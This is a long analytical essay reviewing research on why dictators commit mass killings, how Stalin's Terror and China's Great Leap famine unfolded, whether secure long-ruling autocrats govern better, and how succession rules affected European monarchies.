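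Valentino's book *Final Solutions* treats mass killing as a strategy. According to *The Urban Bias in Research on Civil Wars* (Kalyvas, 2004), the book's central thesis is that leaders kill to achieve their most important ideological goals and to counter what they see as their worst threats. Security should remove the threats, if the ruler recognizes that he is secure, but it does not change his goals.

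### Defeating guerrillas

Some governments fighting guerrillas attack the villagers who feed and hide them, because the fighters themselves are hard to find. Valentino, quoted in Political Violence at Glance's *Political Violence Thought of the Week* (2012), explains that this civilian network is almost defenceless and impossible to conceal. Mao had compared guerrillas to fish swimming in the sea of the people, and attacking civilians is a way to drain that sea. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000 and found strong evidence that governments facing major guerrilla insurgencies often used mass killing as a calculated military strategy.

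Van der Maat lists every leader since 1945 whose government began killing at least 10,000 noncombatants a year. Of the 31 episodes, 19 targeted guerrillas' civilian base, including those begun by Efraín Ríos Montt in Guatemala in 1982 and Saddam Hussein in Iraq in 1988. An episode falls into this group if guerrillas were present and the killing stayed within the areas where they were active. This test is reasonable, but it can't rule out that a government also wanted to destroy a minority and used the war as an opportunity to do so.

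Mass killing may work as a strategy, which would help explain why governments keep choosing it. Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018) quotes a study by Uzonyi and Hanania of all civil wars between 1946 and 2006. They argue that mass killing during a war leaves the opposition less able to fight again, so the peace afterwards lasts longer. Killing that begins after the war creates new grievances without weakening the opposition, and fighting resumes sooner. The first effect is hard to confirm, because governments that can kill on this scale may also be the ones that would have won outright anyway.

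Elected governments have also targeted civilians to defeat guerrillas. Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* studies how Britain defeated Boer guerrillas in South Africa between 1899 and 1902. British troops burned farms and moved the families into camps, where tens of thousands of people died, most of them children. Any government, elected or not, has this motive only when it faces an armed opposition.

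### Removing rivals

The other 12 episodes on van der Maat's list took place away from any guerrilla war, in areas the government already controlled. Many coincided with purges of senior figures in the regime. This is odd because massacres provoke resistance and purges provoke coups, so a cautious ruler would avoid doing both at once.

Van der Maat argues that the massacre makes the purge possible. If a ruler moves directly against a powerful general, the general may overthrow him. If the ruler instead orders the killing of a minority, every local official and commander has to choose whether to take part. The general's followers can change sides by joining in. Those who refuse reveal their loyalties, and the ruler can replace or kill them. By the time the ruler turns on the general, the general has few followers left.

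In Rwanda in 1994, the faction that organised the genocide of the Tutsi also murdered reformist Hutu politicians and local Hutu officials who would not support the killing. Within two weeks it had removed the reformist military command and all the reformist prefects, who controlled regional security. It had defeated its rivals within the Hutu elite, but it lost the war to Tutsi rebels about three months later.

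To test the theory, van der Maat used coups, failed coups and rumoured coups between 1950 and 2004 as signs of rivalry. Mass killing outside guerrilla war began after 6 of the 292 country-years with such signs (2.05%) and 6 of the 2,272 without them (0.26%), so it was about eight times as likely to begin after such signs. Senior figures lost their posts in half of the years with such killing, compared with 13% of other years. Ten leaders who began killings of this kind were less likely to be dead or in prison five years later than similar leaders who had not.

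These findings rest on 12 episodes, three of them under Mao. Half began without a recorded coup or coup rumour, and van der Maat finds rivalry in most of those by reading their histories. Nearly all dictatorships have some factional quarrels, so a researcher looking for rivalry will usually find it.

Van der Maat also uses timing to argue against ideology as a full explanation. A ruler who wanted to kill for ideological reasons and valued his own life would first make himself safe, then do most of his killing when he was most secure. These rulers did much of theirs when they were insecure. But a committed ideologue may not separate protecting himself from killing for his ideology. If he believes that his rivals are working for the class enemy, he will see no reason to deal with the rivals first.

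### Seizing resources

A government may also kill people to avoid sharing wealth with them. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models this choice and predicts that mass killing is most likely in polarised countries with large natural resource rents, low labour productivity and institutions that constrain how the rents are shared.

Suppose oil brings in a billion dollars a year and the government has to divide it equally among a million people, so each person gets 1,000 dollars. Killing someone from a rival group frees that share for the survivors, but the government loses the taxes the victim would have paid. The ruling group loses 2,000 dollars a year if the victim would have paid 3,000 in taxes, but if he would have paid 200, it gains 800, before counting the cost of the killing and any resistance.

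Esteban and colleagues report that data on countries and on individual ethnic groups confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds in mass killing. The data are less direct evidence of rulers' motives. Oil also gives rebels something to fight over, so a government that massacres people in an oil region might be trying to control the oil or to defeat the rebels.

In the model, the government has a reason to kill because it must share the oil. A ruler who could keep it all would gain nothing from having fewer subjects, unless they were in his way or he resented the cost of feeding them.

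### Remaking society

The best quantitative evidence on ideology comes from Kim's 162-country study of revolutionary leaders. After adjusting for war, income, political instability and other factors, Kim estimates that a revolutionary leader had a 1.3% chance of beginning a genocide or politicide in a given year, compared with 0.3% for other leaders.

About half of the revolutionary leaders held an exclusionary ideology, a belief system that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain kinds of people. Such ideologies include strict forms of Marxism-Leninism, rigid anticommunism and doctrines of ethnic superiority. Revolutionaries who held one had about seven times the odds of beginning a mass killing as leaders who took office by regular means. Revolutionaries who didn't had less than twice the odds of leaders who took office regularly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Harff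 likewise found that civil wars and regime collapses were more likely to lead to genocide or politicide when the ruling elite held an exclusionary ideology.

Van der Maat points out that scholars may call an ideology extreme partly because its believers killed so many people, which would make it circular to explain the killing by the ideology. Kim's revolutionaries also differed from other leaders in more than ideology. They had taken enormous risks and won, many had learned that violence works, and they often commanded disciplined organisations that would carry out a massacre. Kim could not determine how much each of these factors contributed.

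Insecurity after the revolution does not seem to explain the pattern, because the risk of mass killing was no lower ten to twenty-five years into a leader's rule than in the first five. This is some of the better evidence that a leader's aims can lead to it even after he has established himself, although none of these leaders was completely secure.

In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), the political theorist Jonathan Leader Maynard argues that ideology often leads to massacres by persuading people that a group of civilians is dangerous and that killing them is legitimate self-defence, and seldom through utopian dreams or pure hatred. Pol Pot's deputy, Nuon Chea, described such a threat decades later in an interview that Kim cites. He said that the regime had been trying to transform society and had failed because enemy spies sabotaged it from the start.

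If Leader Maynard is right, we can't neatly separate ideological killing from killing out of fear. A ruler could be safe and still believe that a whole class or people was plotting against him.

### Who can stop the soldiers

These motives lead to mass killing only if someone will act on them. In *To Kill or to Protect*, Colaresi and Carey (2008) asked why earlier studies had found no consistent link between a state's military strength and genocide. They suggest that the same soldiers can protect the public or massacre part of it, and that an unconstrained leader is more likely to use them for massacre. Among the countries they analysed, all already in a severe political crisis, the effect of larger security forces on the risk of genocide depended on how far institutions constrained the executive.

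*Rulers as Mass Murderers* likewise finds less killing of civilians where more institutions can veto the leader's decisions, but no detectable effect of political participation. The results suggest that institutional vetoes protect people more reliably than voting does.

But constrained governments may also have milder leaders and fewer enemies. Kim's result for revolutionary leaders held after he controlled for a measure of executive constraints, so weak institutions alone don't account for their violence.

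### Stalin's Terror, 1937–1938

By 1937 Stalin had beaten everyone who might have replaced him. In 1929 Leon Trotsky had gone into exile abroad and Nikolai Bukharin had lost his place in the leadership. The state had executed Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev in August 1936 after a show trial. In 1937 and 1938 the state shot about 682,000 people, by the secret police's own count.

Most victims of Stalin's Great Terror were in no position to take power. In July 1937 the Soviet secret police issued Order 00447, which gave each region a quota of people to shoot and a quota to send to camps. The main targets were former kulaks (peasants whom the regime had classed as rich), along with priests, members of old political parties and ordinary criminals. The first quotas provided for more than 70,000 executions. Regional officials asked for higher quotas, Moscow agreed, and the police eventually shot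 about 387,000 people under this order. They shot about 247,000 more in operations against national minorities, above all Poles and Germans.

These operations account for 634,000 deaths, or 93% of the total. Purging the elite therefore can't directly explain most of the killing, though Khrushchev said in 1956 that Stalin's police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. Van der Maat mentions the Soviet Union as a place where mass killing and purges coincided, but his data begin in 1950. His theory fits the Terror in one respect, since regional party bosses had to show their zeal by filling quotas and the police later arrested many of them anyway.

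A more plausible fear was of war. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin expected an attack by Germany or Japan and wanted to destroy anyone who might help the invaders. Stalin closely followed the Spanish Civil War, during which the term "fifth column" came into use for secret supporters of the enemy behind the lines. Fear of such people would explain why the police went after Poles and Germans. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's closest colleague, still defended the Terror on these grounds in old age.

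Fear of war doesn't fully explain the killings. Stalin also had many of his most experienced officers shot, including Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, which made little sense as preparation for an invasion unless he feared his own generals more than the German ones. He stopped the mass operations in November 1938, although war looked no less likely then. Only weeks earlier, the Munich agreement had let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. Perhaps he thought the operations had achieved their purpose, or that the police had become dangerous themselves.

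Fear alone also can't explain why he was willing to kill so many people on so little evidence. Suppose that a ruler thinks there is a probability q that a suspect is a real enemy. He expects an enemy left alive to do him harm H, and killing an innocent person costs him C, whether in conscience or in lost labour. He will have the suspect shot if

qH > (1 − q)C

If only one suspect in twenty is an enemy, H has to be more than 19 times C. For most people C is huge, so they would shoot nineteen innocent people to get one traitor only if the danger were overwhelming. For a ruler who cares nothing about the innocent, C is close to zero, and almost any fear is enough to make him kill. The economists Paul Gregory, Philipp Schröder and Konstantin Sonin used a more elaborate model of this kind to explain why Stalin's police killed so many innocent people.

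The police also manufactured the evidence. Interrogators tortured suspects until they named accomplices, and the police sent the confessions to Stalin as proof of a conspiracy. The more people the police arrested, the larger the conspiracy appeared.

Fear probably explains much of the Terror, but only together with indifference to the victims and a system that kept producing new enemies. Stalin still didn't feel safe after defeating his rivals, and he wasn't completely safe, because a bodyguard could have killed him and Germany did invade in 1941. In the inequality above, a ruler with nothing to fear would have an H of zero and no reason to shoot anyone out of fear. We can't learn from the Terror whether such a ruler would believe he was safe.

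### China's famine, 1959–1961

When the Great Leap Forward began in 1958, the Chinese Communist Party moved peasants into huge communes and took many of them away from farming to make steel and build dams. Nobody planned the famine that followed, which had at least three separate causes.

The first was false reporting. Local officials who announced enormous harvests won praise, while those who reported ordinary ones risked punishment as rightists. The government claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but later lowered the figure to 200 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state collected nearly 40% of it and exported about 4 million tonnes. At 200 kilos a person, those exports could have fed 20 million people for a year.

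Procurement rules would have caused deaths even if nobody had lied. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), by Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, shows this by comparing food production and deaths across regions. The state set its grain quotas in advance, took a larger share from more productive areas and could not adjust the quotas to the actual harvest. In the table's invented example, two counties have equal populations, each person needs 200 kilos of grain a year, and bad weather cuts both harvests by 15%.

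| Kilos of grain per person | Fertile county | Poor county |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Quota fixed in advance | 180 | 30 |
| Expected to remain | 220 | 220 |
| Actual harvest | 340 | 212 |
| Actually remaining | 160 | 182 |

People in both counties go hungry, and those in the fertile one suffer more. Yet the average harvest is 276 kilos a person, far more than anyone needs. If the state had taken an average of 76 kilos a person instead of 105, everyone could have eaten enough.

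Meng and colleagues found that during the famine, and only then, death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person. They estimate that the inflexible quotas account for roughly a third to two-fifths of the famine deaths. The government fixed quotas in advance because it could not trust what local officials told it about the current harvest.

The third cause was Mao's decision to continue the Leap. In April 1959 he circulated a report that 25 million people in fifteen provinces were short of food. He had already begun to call for lower targets, and for a few months the party eased its demands. In July, at a meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai wrote him a private letter criticising the Leap. Mao treated the letter as an attack, dismissed Peng and started a campaign against "right opportunists" that punished more than three million people. The Leap resumed,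 and officials had learned that they could be punished for reporting bad news.

The death rates below are China's official ones, which probably understate the famine badly. Extra deaths are those above the 1957 rate of 10.8 per 1,000 people, which is treated as normal, in a population assumed to stay at 660 million.

| Year | Deaths per 1,000 people | Extra deaths | Share of extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
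| 1958 | 12.0 | 0.8 million | 5% |
| 1959 | 14.6 | 2.5 million | 16% |
| 1960 | 25.4 | 9.7 million | 64% |
| 1961 | 14.2 | 2.3 million | 15% |

Nearly four-fifths of the extra deaths came in 1960 and 1961, after both the April report and Peng's letter. If the true toll was two or three times as large, the proportions could differ, but historians agree that 1960 was the worst year.

Van der Maat counts the Great Leap among the killings that helped a leader defeat his rivals, and notes Peng's fall in 1959. The order of events makes this doubtful. Peng fell because he complained about a disaster that had already begun, so his removal looks more like a consequence of the famine than its purpose. Rivalry helps explain why Mao continued, since retreating in August 1959 would have meant admitting that Peng was right. A ruler with no possible rivals might have found it easier to change course, but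 he would also have had no one like Peng to tell him that he needed to.

### Error or malice?

Some people who expect a secure ruler to be tolerable argue that most deaths under dictators came from error rather than malice. The claim depends on how famine deaths are classified, because there are so many of them. The 682,000 executions in Stalin's Terror were deliberate, but the Great Leap famine killed at least twenty times as many people. If the whole famine counts as a mistake, then mistakes caused most of the deaths under Mao.

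The yearly figures make that hard to defend. Mao's policy can fairly be called an error in 1958 and perhaps in early 1959, when he believed in harvests that did not exist. By the autumn of 1959 he knew that people had gone hungry and that at least one of his most senior colleagues blamed the policy. He could have stopped the exports, cut the quotas or let officials report honestly.

But there is little sign that Mao wanted peasants to die. After the worst reports reached him in autumn 1960, the party changed its policy, and in 1961 China imported millions of tonnes of grain. He may not have known how bad things were before then, partly because he had frightened the people who could have told him. In March 1959, he said it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. The historian Frank Dikötter reads this remark as a sign that Mao accepted mass death.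 Other historians reply that he was talking about cancelling half of the country's industrial projects. Given the context, the second reading seems more likely to me.

Most of these deaths resulted from recklessness rather than error or malice. Mao took an enormous risk with other people's lives and continued despite warnings that it was going badly, because he cared more about the policy and his own authority than about those lives. Error does not explain the Holocaust at all, since Nazi Germany's leaders set out to murder the Jews of Europe and killed about six million. Attributing mass deaths to error is also less reassuring than it seems, because a ruler can be reckless without hating anyone, and being secure in power wouldn't make him more careful.

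### Which motives would survive security

The table divides motives into those that depend on a ruler being threatened or wanting something his subjects have, and those that don't. Most mass killings involved more than one motive.

| Motive | Main evidence | Does it need an insecure or needy ruler? |
|---|---|---|
| Defeating guerrillas | Strong evidence from 147 wars; 19 of van der Maat's 31 large episodes | Yes, it needs an armed opposition |
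| Removing rivals | Such killings began about eight times as often when rivals were active, but there were only 12 | Yes |
| Seizing resources | A model by Esteban and colleagues, with support from country and ethnic-group data | Yes, it needs a ruler who wants more wealth and would otherwise have to share it |
| Remaking society | Kim's revolutionaries with exclusionary ideologies had about seven times the odds of leaders who took office regularly | No |
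| Destroying imagined enemies | Stalin's Terror; Leader Maynard's account of ideology | It needs a ruler who feels insecure, even if he isn't |
| Accepting deaths as the price of a policy | Nearly four-fifths of the Great Leap's extra deaths came after clear warnings | No, though fear of looking weak can prolong it |

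## Do rulers who expect to stay in power govern better?

A secure ruler has fewer reasons to kill. He might also have a reason to treat people well, because he will still be in power to benefit if they prosper. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) traces his interest in this idea to a villager in southern Italy who favoured monarchy because "the King is then owner of the country" and would fix its problems as the owner of a house fixes faulty wiring.

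### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yuxiang, taxed people heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson wanted to know why they would prefer a warlord who stayed and kept taxing them to bandits who robbed them and left.

Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A stationary bandit, who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, does better by taking a share each year. His subjects keep the rest, so they have a reason to plant crops and save. He also gains by preventing murders, because the victims would have paid taxes. McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, argue that such a ruler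 also benefits from providing order and other public goods. Olson calls the ruler's stake in the whole society's income an "encompassing interest". The larger his share of any increase in that income, the more he gains by making the country richer.

All this depends on the ruler's time horizon, or how far ahead he expects to hold power. Suppose he can seize everything in the country, which yields 100 once and nothing afterwards, or collect 40 in taxes every year. He collects the first 40 now, and each year he has a probability p of surviving to collect the next. Taxing is then worth

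40 + 40p + 40p² + … = 40 / (1 − p)

This is more than 100 if p is greater than 0.6. A ruler with a 50% chance of surviving each year expects 80 from taxes, so he gets more by seizing everything. One with an 80% chance expects 200, so he gets more by leaving people enough to keep working. For an impatient ruler who values next year's money at 90% of this year's, p has to exceed 0.67 before taxing is the better choice.

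Rulers can also seize one thing at a time. Say a factory is worth 100 and pays 10 a year in tax. By the same formula, the ruler gains more by leaving it alone only if p is above 0.9. Geddes and colleagues found ouster rates of about 5% a year for monarchs and 16% to 20% for military dictators. At those rates, the factory's taxes are worth 200 to a monarch, who gains more by protecting the factory, and about 50 to 63 to a military dictator, who gains more by seizing it.

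The factory's owner can do this calculation too, and he may never build the factory if he thinks the ruler is in danger of losing power. The ruler can promise not to seize it, but no judge can hold him to the promise. Olson's model assumes that the ruler expects to rule for a long time and that his subjects know it, so Olson thinks the model is too optimistic about autocracies.

### What a secure ruler would still take

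Olson's secure ruler wants as much revenue as possible, which is different from wanting his subjects to be well off. In an invented example, a country would produce 100 with no taxes, and each percentage point of tax lowers its income by 1 because people work and invest less.

| Tax rate | National income | Ruler's revenue | Left for subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
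| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |

A ruler who was certain to reign forever would choose a 50% tax rate. Because he expects to stay, he avoids the 80% rate, which would bring him less money, but he has no reason to lower the rate to 20%. Olson points out that even a selfish majority of voters would choose a lower rate than the autocrat, because they earn wages and profits as well as receiving what the government hands out.

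The same ruler would also build too little. At a 50% tax rate he gets half of any increase in national income, so he would spend 10 million on a road only if it added at least 20 million. A road that added 15 million would leave the country 5 million better off, but he wouldn't build it because he would lose 2.5 million.

Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, but ranchers also slaughter cattle. Under this model, a ruler has a reason to protect people while they produce something he can tax, but no reason to feed a person too old to work, or to spare a critic if silencing him is worth more to the ruler than his taxes. Olson also thinks autocrats harm their societies most through their appetite for armies, prestige and territory, and a ruler with more revenue can spend more on all three.

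The model also assumes that the ruler knows what his policies will do. Mao had good reason to want large grain harvests for years to come, but his Great Leap Forward starved tens of millions of peasants.

### Tenure and property rights

Researchers can't observe how long a ruler expects to stay in power, so Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996), in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, used the number of years he had already ruled. (Olson was a coauthor, so he was testing his own theory.) They justified this measure with data showing that between 1948 and 1982, autocrats faced a 32% chance of a coup attempt in their first year and 20% in their second, but less than 10% in most years after the sixth. An autocrat who has lasted a decade therefore has some reason to expect to last another.

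Clague and colleagues used six measures of how safe property and contracts were, with data from 1969 to 1990. One was the share of a country's money that people kept in banks, since people who fear the government will raid the banks hold cash. The others were inflation, the gap between official and black-market exchange rates, bankers' ratings of the risk that the government would default, and two ratings sold to foreign investors.

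All six measures were better under autocrats who lasted longer, after adjusting for income and the date, although three of the differences could easily be due to chance. When Clague and colleagues followed the same countries over time, five of the six improved significantly the longer an autocrat stayed in power. The table shows what their comparison across countries predicts for a country with an income of $2,500 per person in 1980. For democracies, the table counts years since the democratic system began.

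| Measure | Autocrat, 2 years | Autocrat, 25 years | Democracy, 2 years | Democracy, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money in banks | 73% | 75% | 77% | 81% |
| Investor rating (0 to 50) | 16.7 | 20.1 | 6.3 | 19.7 |
| Credit rating (0 to 100) | 38 | 44 | 59 | 62 |

Another 23 years under the same autocrat raise a country's credit rating by only about six points, which still leaves it well below that of a new democracy with the same income. New democracies do much worse on the investor rating, which fits Clague and colleagues' view that a first election doesn't create reliable courts.

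Good policy might lengthen a reign, in which case the correlation would be weak evidence that expecting to stay improves policy. Clague and colleagues argue that good policy should lengthen a leader's tenure at least as much in democracies, where voters can reward success. Yet within countries, an elected leader's time in office was associated with a significant improvement on only one of the six measures. Their argument is reasonable, but term limits also remove popular elected leaders, which would weaken the link in democracies whatever its cause.

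They also tried to predict each autocrat's tenure from his age when he took power and how long his predecessor had lasted, neither of which his policies could affect. This would have been a better test if the two had predicted tenure well, but together they explained only 12% of the variation. The results were mixed, and the share of money in banks moved significantly in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

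Another possibility is that able rulers both last longer and govern better, without ever feeling safer. To check this, Clague and colleagues controlled for how long each autocrat ruled in total. Five of the six measures still improved the longer he had been in power, three of them significantly. They also found that an autocrat's tenure mattered less where a legislature had some power. This fits the theory, since how long a ruler expects to stay in power should matter most when nobody else can protect property from him.

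The study left out most communist countries, so it is a poor guide to rulers like Stalin and Mao. It also measured how safe people's money was, and a government can honour its debts while torturing its critics.

### Long reigns and slow growth

Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about long tenure. They studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009. For each extra year a ruler had been in office, annual growth in income per person was about 0.13 percentage points lower. After twenty years that comes to 2.6 points, more than the average growth rate of 1.6% in their data. Long tenure also went with higher inflation and less democratic institutions.

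The effect on growth shrank to about 0.09 points a year when they added Latin America, and was about the same size when they used five-year averages. They found no effect in oil-producing countries, where a ruler can live off the oil whatever happens to the rest of the economy. The effect also disappeared in countries with a long history of statehood, so it may apply more to young states with weak institutions than to dictators in general. Some of the rulers in the sample were elected.

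Papaioannou and van Zanden believe that dictators govern fairly well at first and worse later. Their examples include Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire and Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, whose countries did rather well early in their rule and then became much poorer. But their main estimate assumes that each extra year in power does the same damage, so it can't show whether the early years were good. The examples are also a selected group. New rulers face the greatest risk of a coup. If a bad economy raises that risk, rulers who last for decades will tend to be those whose first years went well, and their records would appear to get worse over time even if tenure had no effect.

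A post on Utrecht University's Economic and Social History Blog applies the cycle to Vladimir Putin. Russia's economy recovered under him, then began to stagnate in his second decade. Russia is a poor example, because it exports a lot of oil and Papaioannou and van Zanden found no such effect on growth in oil producers.

Papaioannou and van Zanden offered two explanations in 2012. The first, from Olson's own theory, is that an ageing dictator has fewer years left, so he starts to behave like a roving bandit again. The second is the dictator's dilemma, in which frightened subordinates hide bad news from him. The published version of their paper, *The dictator effect* (2014), combines the second explanation with a "winner effect", in which power changes the dictator's personality.

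Old age probably shortens rulers' horizons less than one might expect. Clague and colleagues note that an 80-year-old American man could expect to live more than another five years. In the examples above, taxing the whole country for five years would bring in 200, twice as much as plundering it. The factory would be less safe, because five years of its taxes are worth only 50. Bad information and changes in personality are more worrying explanations, because a longer horizon would not fix either.

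### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because investors' confidence and growth are different things. But the two studies contradict each other on inflation, which fell with an autocrat's tenure in one study and rose with a ruler's tenure in the other.

The two studies covered different countries and years, and they also counted time in power differently. Clague and colleagues used the logarithm of years in power, which gives most weight to the early years. This means that nearly two-thirds of the change they model between a ruler's second year and his twenty-fifth happens by his tenth. Papaioannou and van Zanden's main method counts every year equally, so about two-thirds of the change comes after the tenth year. If rulers govern better once they have survived the first dangerous years and then slowly get worse, the first study could have found the early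 improvement and the second the later decline. That is a guess, and testing it would require applying both methods to the same rulers.

Performance also affects tenure. Treisman (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason*, finds that faster economic growth improves a leader's odds of staying in power in the short run. This would make long reigns look better than they are. It could explain some of the benefit that Clague and colleagues found. It could also have hidden some of the harm in Papaioannou and van Zanden's data, since they assumed that growth did not affect tenure.

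Clague and colleagues point out that plunder can also lengthen a reign, since an insecure ruler may seize property to pay his soldiers and so stay in power. He then appears in the data as a long-serving ruler with a bad record, although he behaved badly because he expected to fall. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger.

Years already served are also a crude measure of how long a ruler expects to stay in power. Of two presidents in their tenth year, one might have a loyal army and plan to rule until he dies, while the other has heard that his generals are meeting without him and is moving money abroad. The theory predicts opposite behaviour from them, but both studies would record ten years for each.

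A long reign can also make a country worse even when the ruler expects to stay in power for many more years. Suppose a president gives his brother-in-law a monopoly on cement in his second year. At that point he could cancel it and only upset his family. By his twentieth year, the brother-in-law's friends run the customs service and the largest bank, and cancelling it might start a coup. The president still expects to rule for another decade and would gain from cheaper cement, but he leaves the monopoly alone. Treisman also presents evidence that leaders grow more conservative the longer they hold power, which would make old mistakes harder to correct.

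### How much of the argument holds up

Olson's claim that rulers in immediate danger have a reason to plunder is plausible, and Clague and colleagues' results moderately support it. The case that rulers keep improving as they become more secure is much weaker. After the first decade or so the evidence is poor, and in Africa and the Near East it suggests that they get worse.

Short horizons might also help explain why personalist dictatorships do badly. Blattman and colleagues report that average annual growth between 1961 and 2010 was 1.4% in personalist autocracies, 2.3% in institutionalised ones and 2.4% in democracies. They suggest that personalist rulers may have shorter horizons and so more reason to seize private capital, and they find some evidence of lower private investment. Rulers with short horizons should also be more inclined to print money, but they find no robust difference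 in how often inflation crises occurred. A party or legislature that helps a regime last can also stop its leader from seizing private capital, so it is hard to tell whether investors are relying on the leader's long horizon or on the institutions that constrain him.

Olson's argument is least useful for predicting the worst things rulers do. In his model, a ruler who kills a taxpayer loses revenue, and loses more if he expects to stay in power. Yet the revolutionary leaders in Kim's study were no less dangerous after ten years in power. By then many of them had good reason to expect to stay longer, and so to want their subjects alive and paying taxes, but some evidently cared more about other goals.

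## How do rulers behave when succession is settled or does not concern them?

A ruler who expects to reign until he dies still has a limited time horizon. Olson thought a king would plan further ahead if he expected his child to succeed him and cared how the child fared. But an heir also stands to gain from the ruler's death.

### The crown-prince problem

In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) draw on the political scientist John Herz and the economist Gordon Tullock to describe a ruler's dilemma over whether to name an heir. A ruler's supporters are loyal partly because he rewards them. As he ages, they start to wonder who will reward them next. If he has not named an heir, they have reason to prepare for a struggle over the throne, and perhaps to start it early. Naming an heir reassures them, but the heir then has more to gain from a coup than anyone else, and his position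 helps him gather allies. Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952.

Tullock proposed choosing a successor who would gain more by waiting than by attempting a coup. Suppose a king is 50, everyone in his family lives to 65, a coup has an even chance of success, and a plotter who fails dies. The king's 20-year-old son would reign for 30 years if he waited. A coup now would give him an even chance of reigning for 45 years, or 22.5 on average, so he should wait. The king's 45-year-old brother would reign for only 5 years if he waited, but could expect 10 from a coup.

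Real sons do not always wait to inherit. Henry II of England had his eldest son crowned during his own reign, and the son rebelled against him three years later.

### Naming no one, changing favourites and killing relatives

Many rulers refuse to name a successor. Elizabeth I of England told the Scottish ambassador that her people disliked whatever government they had and kept their "eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed", according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022). Most modern autocrats also avoid naming a successor.

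Rulers who choose a successor often regret it. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) describes how Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency of Kazakhstan to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019 but kept much of his power as head of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced Nazarbayev out of that post and arrested his allies. Choosing a relative can also anger the rest of the elite. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him.

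Another response is to keep changing the heir. Mao's first heir apparent, Liu Shaoqi, died in custody in 1969. The party named Lin Biao as successor in its constitution that year. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, accused of plotting a coup. Mao promoted two more possible heirs before he died.

Some rulers kill their relatives, as Mehmed III did when he became Ottoman sultan in 1595 and had his nineteen brothers strangled. But relatives can also be allies. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that European monarchs with more living relatives were less likely to lose their thrones. Male relatives mainly protected them against challengers from outside the family. A formal model in *The Prince--or Better No Prince?* likewise implies that an appointed heir threatens the ruler but can shield him from other challengers.

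### Letting the eldest son inherit

Primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, takes the choice of successor away from the ruler. Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with elective monarchy, in which the elite chose the king (usually from one royal family), and with succession by the ruler's eldest brother. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

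| | Eldest son inherits | Elite chooses | Eldest brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Monarchs under primogeniture faced an estimated risk of deposition about 63% lower than elected monarchs, after adjusting for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. Perhaps primogeniture took hold only where kings were already strong, but the gap was about the same size when monarchs were compared within the twelve states that changed their succession rules. This comparison removes lasting differences between states, but kings might still have imposed primogeniture just after they became strong enough to do so.

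Monarchs succeeded by a brother were about four times as likely to have lost the throne to domestic enemies as those succeeded by a son. This fits Tullock's argument, but the causation may partly run the other way. A rebel who kills a king seldom crowns his son, so some of the sons may have inherited because nobody had deposed their fathers.

Settled succession also spared ordinary people some wars. Kokkonen and Sundell, in an article excerpted in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (Opalo 2020), studied 28 states over 800 years and used monarchs' natural deaths to isolate the effect of succession. An approaching war does not usually cause a natural death, so a war that follows one is more likely to be a result of it. They found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, and that wars of succession became much rarer when hereditary monarchy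 replaced elective monarchy.

Kokkonen and Sundell's later book with Jørgen Møller, *The Politics of Succession*, covers 27 monarchies. Their summary of it, *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, reports that primogeniture was associated with fewer civil wars at successions, fewer coups and longer-lasting dynasties. Primogeniture also put children and incompetent people on the throne. Henry III of England became king at nine in 1216, and his regents had to fight a civil war and make concessions to the nobles.

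### Hereditary rule and growth

Kings with safe heirs faced fewer coups and wars, but that doesn't show they governed better from day to day. *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (Besley and Reynal-Querol, 2017) looks for evidence in economic growth. Besley and Reynal-Querol collected family histories for 2,097 leaders in 197 countries between 1874 and 2004, and classed a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country. About 6% qualified. The table gives average annual growth in income per person. It counts constraints as strong only at the highest score on Polity's seven-point scale, and as weak at every other score.

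| | Weak constraints | Strong constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Hereditary leader | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Other leader | 0.9% | 1.9% |

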